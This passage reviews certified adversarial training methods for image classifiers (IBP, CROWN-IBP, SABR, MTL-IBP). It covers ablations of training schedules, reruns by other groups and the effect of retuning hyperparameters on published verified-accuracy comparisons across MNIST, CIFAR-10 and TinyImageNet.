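Adding the balance penalty last lowers verified error by 1.16 points at 160 epochs but by only 0.15 at 70, which is well within the spread. This is unexpected because short ramps leave more neurons inactive, which should make the penalty matter more. The penalty may have too little time to work, since it acts for only 21 epochs of the short schedule and its weight falls throughout the ramp.

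The longer schedule has 80 ramp epochs instead of 20, but it also has 79 epochs at the full radius instead of 49, and its first learning-rate cut comes at epoch 120 instead of epoch 50. The ablation can't separate the effects of these changes.

A smaller experiment on TinyImageNet compares ramps of 10 and 20 epochs within a fixed total of 80 epochs. With the complete recipe, CNN-7 had verified errors of 82.45% and 82.36%, respectively. With normalization alone, the errors were 82.92% and 82.84%. Doubling the ramp and shortening the final phase to compensate made almost no difference. But these are single runs at a radius of 1/255, and ramp length may matter more at 8/255, where the bounds are harder to tighten.

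### Other networks, datasets and radii

For other settings, Shi and colleagues compare only the complete recipe with plain IBP. Both use full normalization, so the difference measures the combined effect of the initialization and penalties. Training lasts 70 epochs on MNIST, 160 on CIFAR-10 and 80 on TinyImageNet, with a 20-epoch ramp.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Verified error, plain IBP (%) | Verified error, complete recipe (%) | Gain (points) |
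|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | CNN-7 | 12.03 ± 0.09 | 11.03 ± 0.13 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | Wide-ResNet | 12.93 ± 0.17 | 11.76 ± 0.07 | 1.17 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | ResNeXt | 15.36 ± 0.94 | 13.43 ± 0.17 | 1.93 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 67.01 ± 0.29 | 65.58 ± 0.32 | 1.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide-ResNet | 67.45 ± 0.21 | 65.91 ± 0.14 | 1.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNeXt | 68.28 ± 0.15 | 66.91 ± 0.40 | 1.37 |
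| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 82.84 | 82.36 | 0.48 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide-ResNet | 83.17 | 82.75 | 0.42 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | ResNeXt | 87.10 | 85.78 | 1.32 |

All nine rows show a gain. CNN-7 also gains at four other radii, by 0.12 points on MNIST at 0.1, 0.71 on MNIST at 0.3, 1.60 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.84 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. The results at these radii and on TinyImageNet come from single runs, so the smallest gains could be noise, and their consistent direction is better evidence than any single result.

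These results don't show how much each component contributes in other networks, and the contributions could well change with depth. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* measured the IBP loss before training and found it almost two orders of magnitude larger in CNN-7 than in the five-layer CNN-5. In an 18-layer residual network, it was several orders of magnitude larger than in either. A component that limits the explosion has a larger one to limit in such a network, and ResNeXt does gain the most on TinyImageNet.

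Mao, Müller and colleagues trained versions of CNN-7 from half to 16 times the standard width and found that widening the network improved certified accuracy about as much as several years of progress in training methods. The ablation holds width fixed, so it can't show whether the components would add as much to a wider network.

### Short against long schedules

Before this recipe, competitive CIFAR-10 results required thousands of epochs, and *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) still used a 3,200-epoch schedule. The table compares two of the long runs at 8/255 with the 160-epoch runs. GPU-hours are the reported training times multiplied by the number of GPUs.

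| Training run | Epochs | Verified error (%) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP, original form | 3,200 | 66.94 | 101 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 2,000 | 66.62 | 58 |
| Plain IBP, full normalization | 160 | 67.01 (mean) | 2.4 |
| Complete recipe | 160 | 65.58 (mean), 65.03 (best) | 2.6 |

The first row is Zhang and colleagues' result, and the second is Xu and colleagues'. The best run of the complete recipe beats them by 1.91 and 1.59 points, respectively, with about 1/38 and 1/22 of the computation. But that run is the best of five, and the earlier papers didn't repeat their main results. The mean of the five runs leads by 1.36 and 1.04 points.

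The networks differ too, because the earlier ones lacked normalization in some layers. Plain IBP with full normalization comes within 0.4 points of both long runs after 160 epochs, so most of the shortening doesn't require the initialization or the penalties. Even the bare CNN-7 had a lower error, at 69.43%, than the 70.81% that Zhang and colleagues got from plain IBP after 3,200 epochs on a different network. Some of the old schedule was probably unnecessary, at least with the smaller batches of the newer runs. Those runs make about 63,000 weight updates in total, compared with 156,000 in the older ones.

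The GPU-time ratios are approximate because training on four GPUs is rarely four times as fast as training on one. Multiplying the long runs' training time by four therefore probably overstates how long they would have taken on a single GPU. But nearly all of the reduction comes from training for fewer epochs. The original IBP schedule took about 51 GPU-seconds per epoch, slightly less than the 55 to 64 of the complete recipe.

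TinyImageNet follows the same pattern. The best earlier result, by Xu and colleagues, was a verified error of 84.14% after 800 epochs. CNN-7 reached 82.36% after 80 epochs with the complete recipe and 82.84% with normalization alone. Xu and colleagues cropped the images from 64 × 64 to 56 × 56 pixels, so the results differ in input size as well as schedule and network.

### Reruns by other groups

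Two other groups have rerun the complete recipe on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but no later study appears to have repeated the ablation row by row. The evidence for how much each component contributes therefore comes from one research group's code.

Mao and colleagues obtained a mean verified error of 65.01 ± 0.28% over three seeds, with a clean error of 51.26 ± 0.23%. This verified error is 0.57 points below the original mean. They trained for 240 epochs and used complete verification, and either change could explain the difference.

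Kaulen and colleagues reran the training with the CTRAIN library and got a verified error of 66.37% and a clean error of 51.96%. They compare their result with the published best run, as Mao and colleagues do, and call the differences across their reruns negligible. Their verified error is 1.34 points above that best run but only 0.79 points above the original mean. Their larger batches may have contributed to the higher error.

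The verifier may also have contributed, since the rerun used CROWN, a method based on linear relaxations. CROWN bounds are usually tighter than IBP bounds, but Zhang and colleagues found the reverse for IBP-trained networks. At radius 8/255, one small CIFAR-10 network had a verified error of 73.34% with IBP bounds and 82.68% with CROWN.

Both reruns match the overall result to within about a point, but neither tests the individual parts. Kaulen and colleagues later let an automated search choose the weight on the penalties, between 0 and 1. All 12 configurations they list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 have a positive weight, from 0.13 to 0.77. This is only weak support for the penalties, since the search would rarely settle on exactly zero even if the weight had no effect.

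## How much published results change when settings are retuned

When researchers publish a new training method, they usually tune it themselves and quote the results of older methods from earlier papers, so some of the new method's lead may come from the tuning. Mao and colleagues tested this in the CTBENCH benchmark by retuning old and new IBP-based methods together, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same with a broader automated search.

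### One codebase and a grid search

Mao and colleagues implemented IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, MTL-IBP, TAPS and STAPS (which combines TAPS and SABR) in a single library. For each method and benchmark, they searched for the settings with the highest certified accuracy, varying the L1 penalty, kappa (up to 0.3) and some of the method's own parameters. They kept the clean warm-up, the ramp and the weight of the width and balance penalties fixed for each benchmark, so the study doesn't test the effect of retuning the schedule.

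Plain IBP on MNIST at radius 0.3 is the only case with a step-by-step comparison. The published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in the new library, and tuned settings gave 93.80%, so 62 of the 70 additional certified images were gained with tuning. Clean accuracy rose from 97.67% to 98.54%.

The L1 penalty contributed about a quarter of a point, since the tuned configuration certified 93.56% without it. Much of the rest may come from the training radius, which was 0.4 for this test in Shi and colleagues' work and 0.3 in Mao and colleagues' work. The smaller radius would also help explain the higher clean accuracy.

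Mao and colleagues say that an improvement can't, in general, be split into separate contributions from better code and better tuning, such as 0.08 and 0.62 points here. Their normalization fixes make it possible to tune kappa, so the effects of the fixes and the tuning overlap. Published results are also usually the best of three seeds, so running the old code once with the new settings wouldn't give a comparable number.

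Their comparison ran their own library and the original MTL-IBP code on CNN-5 with settings tuned for CNN-7. With IBP, their library certified 92.88% and the original code 81.81%. The gaps were much smaller for SABR (92.62% and 90.87%) and MTL-IBP (92.49% and 91.45%). The settings came from their library, which gives it an advantage. The normalization faults should matter little for plain IBP, so its 11-point gap is hard to attribute to them. The gap may instead arise because settings that work in one codebase can work badly in another.

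The L1 penalty is the only setting that Mao and colleagues varied by itself for IBP on all five benchmarks. The table compares results without the penalty to results with the best non-zero coefficient they list.

| Dataset and radius | Clean / certified without L1 (%) | Best non-zero coefficient | Clean / certified with L1 (%) | Change in certified (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.92 / 98.21 | 0.000002 | 98.87 / 98.26 | +0.05 |
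| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.52 / 93.56 | 0.000001 | 98.54 / 93.82 | +0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.81 / 55.45 | 0.000001 | 67.49 / 55.99 | +0.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 0.000001 | 48.31 / 34.36 | −0.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.68 / 19.04 | 0.00001 | 26.77 / 19.82 | +0.78 |

The gain on TinyImageNet and the loss on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are both more than three times the standard deviation between seeds. The gain at 2/255 is not, because IBP's certified accuracy varies by 0.68 points there. A coefficient of 0.000005 at 2/255 lowered certified accuracy to 54.11%, so a penalty that is slightly too strong lowers accuracy by more than the best penalty raises it.

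### Searching for whole trade-off curves

Tuning for certified accuracy alone gives one point on the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, and that point can differ between papers. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare Pareto fronts. A configuration is on the Pareto front if no other configuration improves one of the two accuracies without lowering the other.

Each search started with 10 random configurations. The program then fitted one statistical model for clean accuracy and another for certified accuracy to the results so far. It next trained the configuration with the largest expected increase in the area under the front, subject to minimum accuracies such as 60% clean and 40% certified on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. For each method and benchmark, Kaulen and colleagues ran three searches with different seeds, each with 100 trials.

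The two studies explored quite different ranges:

| Setting | Grid search | Pareto search |
|---|---|---|
| Clean epochs | 0 on MNIST, otherwise 1 | 0 to 5 |
| Ramp epochs | 20, 80 or 120, fixed by benchmark | 10 to 75% of the run |
| Kappa | 0 to 0.3 | Start and end anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Training radius ÷ test radius | 1 in most settings | 1 to 2 |
| Weight of width and balance penalties | 0.5, or 0.2 on TinyImageNet | 0 to 1 |
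| Optimizer | Adam | Adam, AdamW or RAdam |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.00001 to 0.1 |
| Batch size | 128, or 256 on MNIST | 512 |
| SABR's small box ÷ full box | Published value, or larger | 0.001 to 0.5 |
| MTL-IBP's weight on the IBP loss | 0.01 to 0.05 or 0.4 to 0.6, by benchmark | 0.001 to 0.5 |

Running a complete verifier on every network would have taken too long, so Kaulen and colleagues estimated certified accuracy during the search with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN bounds. They ran a complete verifier, αβ-CROWN, only on networks from the front. The search alone took 96 hours for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 1,577 hours for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet, on H100 GPUs.

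### Accuracy before and after

The table gives clean and certified accuracy for the original publications, the grid search and the Pareto search. Each value in the last column comes from the network that Kaulen and colleagues picked from the Pareto front to compare with the grid search.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Original, clean / certified (%) | Grid search, clean / certified (%) | Pareto search, clean / certified (%) |
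|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
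| | SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92 / 17.87 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 25.62 / 17.93 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 97.67 / 93.10 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.52 / 94.00 |
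| | CROWN-IBP | 98.18 / 92.98 | 98.48 / 93.90 | 97.94 / 93.25 |
| | SABR | 98.75 / 93.40 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 98.75 / 93.55 |
| | MTL-IBP | 98.80 / 93.62 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 98.66 / 93.73 |

Mao and colleagues quote the original SABR figure for MNIST, 93.40%. Kaulen and colleagues give 92.98%, a difference almost as large as the published gap between IBP and MTL-IBP on that benchmark.

CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 gained 8.73 points of clean accuracy and 3.83 points of certified accuracy over the grid search. However, Mao and colleagues used loss fusion, while Kaulen and colleagues left it out on CIFAR-10 because results were generally better without it. Shi and colleagues had already reached 56.39% certified accuracy at this radius with the slower version without loss fusion and beta fixed at 1, so tuning can account for only part of the 3.83-point gain.

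SABR gains even more on TinyImageNet, by 11.52 points of clean and 6.46 points of certified accuracy, and the difference in search ranges may explain this. The grid search used small boxes 0.4 times as wide as the full box and was set up to try only larger ones. The best configurations of the Pareto search used boxes 0.001 to 0.002 times as wide as the full box, so the IBP bounds covered little more than a single adversarial point.

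The Pareto search had the opposite limitation at large radii because it capped this ratio at 0.5, although the grid search had found 0.7 best on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 0.8 best on MNIST at 0.3. The cap may be why SABR certified fewer images on both benchmarks than it did in the grid search. Several MTL-IBP configurations also ended at the edge of their search range, with an IBP weight of 0.001 on TinyImageNet and 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

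For IBP at 8/255, the search raised clean accuracy by 2.47 points but certified accuracy by only 0.07. On MNIST at 0.3, it hardly improved on the grid search for any method. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that IBP-based training has probably reached its limit there.

### Which settings mattered most

Kaulen and colleagues used an analysis of variance to estimate each setting's importance, which is the share of the variation in predicted accuracy that the setting accounts for.

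For IBP, the starting and final values of kappa were highly important on every benchmark. The configuration lists apparently give the final value as a fraction of the starting value, because some final values would otherwise be larger than the starting ones. Multiplying the two gives final kappas between 0.18 and 0.93 in the nine IBP configurations listed for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Shi and colleagues and the grid search both used a final kappa of 0.

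The training radius also mattered for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet. At 8/255, the listed network with the highest clean accuracy (62.20% clean, 28.33% certified) trained at almost exactly the test radius and ended with kappa at 0.72. The network with the highest certified accuracy (50.98% clean, 35.35% certified) trained at 1.47 times the test radius, or about 11.7/255, and ended with kappa at 0.46. A higher kappa offsets a larger radius, so the two settings need to be tuned together. This may be why Shi and colleagues, who used no ordinary loss after the clean epoch, found that raising the radius by 10% had little effect.

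Kappa was also important for CROWN-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that later work should not have dropped the gradual transition from the ordinary to the certified loss. But in many of their configurations kappa falls only moderately, for example from 0.85 to 0.63 in the CROWN-IBP network at 2/255. The benefit may therefore come from keeping some ordinary loss throughout training rather than from the transition, and the search doesn't separate the two.

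CROWN-IBP's final beta, which sets how much of the tighter linear relaxation bound remains after the ramp, strongly affected certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The listed configurations used a final beta between 0.87 and 1 at radius 2/255 and no more than 0.06 at 8/255. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that the linear relaxation is worth keeping only at the smaller radius. On TinyImageNet, lowering the weights on the width and balance penalties gave strictly better trade-offs.

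For SABR, the relative size of the small box, the number of attack steps and the attack radius mattered on every benchmark. For MTL-IBP, the weight on the IBP loss mattered most, and the training and attack radii also mattered on many benchmarks. Both methods often did best with a training radius above the test radius.

The next table gives the clean and ramp epochs for the listed configurations. These include both ends of each front and, where a front has three listed, one from the middle.

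| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255, clean + ramp | CIFAR-10, 8/255, clean + ramp | TinyImageNet, clean + ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1–3 + 67–89 | 2–4 + 129–163 | 0–4 + 51–80 |
| CROWN-IBP | 3–4 + 54–74 | 0–2 + 111–162 | 3–4 + 59–65 |
| SABR | 1–3 + 104–108 | 4–5 + 102–147 | 1–2 + 25–44 |
| MTL-IBP | 4–5 + 74–83 | 0–4 + 111–160 | 5 + 86–87 |
| Grid search, all methods | 1 + 80 | 1 + 120 | 1 + 80 |
| Total epochs, Pareto search | 160 | 260 | 160 |

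Kaulen and colleagues report that a longer ramp helped SABR on CIFAR-10, while a shorter one helped on TinyImageNet. Box width may explain the difference, because narrower boxes produce narrower bounds and the network needs less time to adjust to them. With the listed settings, SABR's small boxes had a radius of roughly 0.001/255 to 0.004/255 on TinyImageNet, compared with about 0.03/255 to 0.09/255 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. MTL-IBP propagates the full box, and its ramp on TinyImageNet was slightly longer than in the grid search.

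Epoch counts are hard to compare when batch sizes differ. An epoch on CIFAR-10 has about 98 weight updates at 512 images per batch, compared with 391 at the usual 128. SABR's ramp of about 105 epochs at 2/255 therefore has only a third as many updates as the grid search's 80-epoch ramp. The gap is wider on TinyImageNet, where the short ramps have about 7,000 updates in 36 epochs, compared with 63,000 in the grid search.

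The same applies to the clean warm-up. Kaulen and colleagues attribute better MTL-IBP results at 2/255 partly to more clean epochs, but five epochs at their batch size are about 490 updates, only about 100 more than the 391 in the single epoch of earlier recipes. Their learning rates for these networks were also 6 to 12 times the usual 0.0005, so the same number of updates doesn't mean the same amount of training. Someone who trains with batches of 128 can't assume that five clean epochs will help.

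Importance also depends on the range searched. The clean warm-up could vary only from zero to five epochs, while the learning rate could vary by a factor of 10,000. A setting with low importance may still be essential if every value in its range works.

Kaulen and colleagues also tested how much a full search adds when a good configuration is already known. They took the published MTL-IBP configurations for CIFAR-10 and varied only the weight on the IBP loss, using 20 values from 0.000001 to 1. The full search produced a competitive front at both radii but beat this sweep only at 2/255. For someone with a well-tuned configuration at 8/255, changing only this weight may be enough.

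### Other differences between the runs

The choice of verifier accounts for part of the apparent gains from tuning. Shi and colleagues certified 52.85% of images at 2/255 using IBP bounds. The IBP network from the grid search reached 54.22% with the same bounds and 55.99% with complete verification. Of its 3.14-point gain, 1.77 points come from the stronger verifier and 1.37 from a better network.

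Differences between complete verifiers are much smaller. When Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB, the verifier they used, with OVAL on CIFAR-10, the results differed on only 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and on nine at 8/255. The Pareto search used a third verifier, αβ-CROWN, and both studies allowed 1,000 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. But an H100 can do more work in that time than the cheaper hardware used for the grid search. On MNIST, Kaulen and colleagues allowed only 300 seconds, which may have lowered their certified accuracies slightly.

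The fast bounds used during the Pareto search also favour some methods. For the IBP networks on the front at 8/255, ranking by certified accuracy gave exactly the same order with these bounds as with complete verification. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.33, where 1 means identical order. The search may therefore have missed good MTL-IBP configurations whose robustness only a complete verifier could prove. Each correlation is based on only about ten networks.

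Both studies tuned on the same images they used for the final results. To measure the effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 searches with 20% of the training images held out for tuning. The resulting fronts were worse on the test images everywhere at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues show the difference only in plots and don't give an average. Holding out images also leaves fewer for training, which could explain some of the drop. The fronts kept similar shapes, so the comparison between methods may be more reliable than the absolute accuracies. The example in *CTRAIN*, the RWTH Aachen University library that runs the search, now tunes on held-out images.

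Choosing the best of many runs also favors lucky seeds. If 20 configurations are equally good and their results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best single result will be about 0.6 points too high on average. Kaulen and colleagues trained each configuration only once during the search. When they retrained configurations from the CIFAR-10 fronts at 2/255 with three seeds, some were worse on both measures than others from the same front.

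They count a difference as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they observed between seeds. That threshold is too low for some of the grid-search results. Mao and colleagues measured standard deviations of 0.68 points for IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 and 0.62 for SABR's at 8/255. Their main results also come from one fixed seed. For IBP at 2/255, that seed gave 55.99%, while the mean over three seeds was 55.32%.

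The optimizer also changed. Earlier work on these methods used Adam, but 28 of the 35 configurations listed for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet use RAdam or AdamW. RAdam is the most common, with 19, and limits Adam's steps at the start of training. This may suit the IBP initialization, because Adam's first steps can easily be too large for its small weights, but neither study tested this. The Pareto search also used larger batches, which tend to make certified training worse and so probably hurt its results.

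Every certified run in both studies used the IBP initialization and a network with batch normalization before every ReLU, so neither study can show what these two components contribute. The 2021 ablation remains the main evidence on them. The Pareto search varied the penalties and allowed their weight to be zero, but only two of the 35 listed configurations use zero, and both give the certified loss less than 7% of the final weight.

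Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) released 145 of the trained networks in *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, so other researchers can compare verifiers or measure neuron states without repeating the search.

### Tuning gains compared with the gaps between methods

Mao and colleagues conclude that the claimed advantage of recent algorithms drops significantly once the older methods are given fair settings. This is true at large radii but much less true at small ones. The table compares IBP with MTL-IBP, using the certified accuracies above. A negative lead means IBP certified more images.

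| Dataset and radius | MTL-IBP's lead, original (points) | Lead after grid search (points) | Lead after Pareto search (points) | IBP's total gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.10 | −0.27 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 | −0.08 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 | 8.55 | 3.14 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 | 9.07 | 3.73 |

In the two large-radius settings, retuning IBP changed its certified accuracy by about the original gap between the methods or more. The remaining differences are within the variation between seeds. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MTL-IBP originally also led by 4.41 points in clean accuracy. One retuned IBP network reached 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy, which leaves MTL-IBP ahead by 1.59 points in clean accuracy and 0.18 points in certified accuracy.

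At 8/255, the older methods do better towards the end of the front with high clean accuracy. A CROWN-IBP network with 61.43% clean and 28.72% certified accuracy beats a SABR network with 59.12% and 28.68%. Earlier comparisons missed this because they reported single configurations closer to the end with high certified accuracy.

Many of the images that one method fails to certify also fail with every other method. On MNIST at 0.3, Mao and colleagues found 452 of the 10,000 test images that none of their six methods could certify. The IBP network failed on 620, so switching to any of the other five methods could have gained at most 168 images. The possible gain is larger on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where no method certified 5,206 of the images. The other 47.94% of the test set were certified by at least one method, but no single method certified more than 35.41%. Methods with nearly equal certified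 accuracy can therefore certify partly different images.

Retuning did not close the gap between IBP and MTL-IBP at small radii. The gap is more than twice as large as IBP's total gain, even though part of that gain comes from stronger verification. On TinyImageNet it widened slightly because MTL-IBP improved too. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP's gap to MTL-IBP fell from 7.30 to 3.60 points between the two studies, partly because of the change in loss fusion.

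The gap between SABR and MTL-IBP depends much more on tuning. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP led by 6.77 points of certified accuracy after the grid search. The best SABR network from the Pareto search reached 28.86% certified accuracy, which cut the lead to 1.81 points, and had slightly higher clean accuracy than MTL-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the gap fell from 0.80 to 0.10 points. Kaulen and colleagues write that earlier evaluations underestimated older methods in particular, but SABR, one of the newer methods, gained the most in their study.

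Retuning also affects conclusions about architecture. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with narrower, wider, shallower and deeper networks. The wide CNN-7 did very well across the front, consistent with earlier advice to use wider networks. But with SABR, the standard CNN-7 supplied more than half of the combined front, mostly at high certified accuracy. The verifier had only 300 seconds per image, which may have disadvantaged the wide networks.
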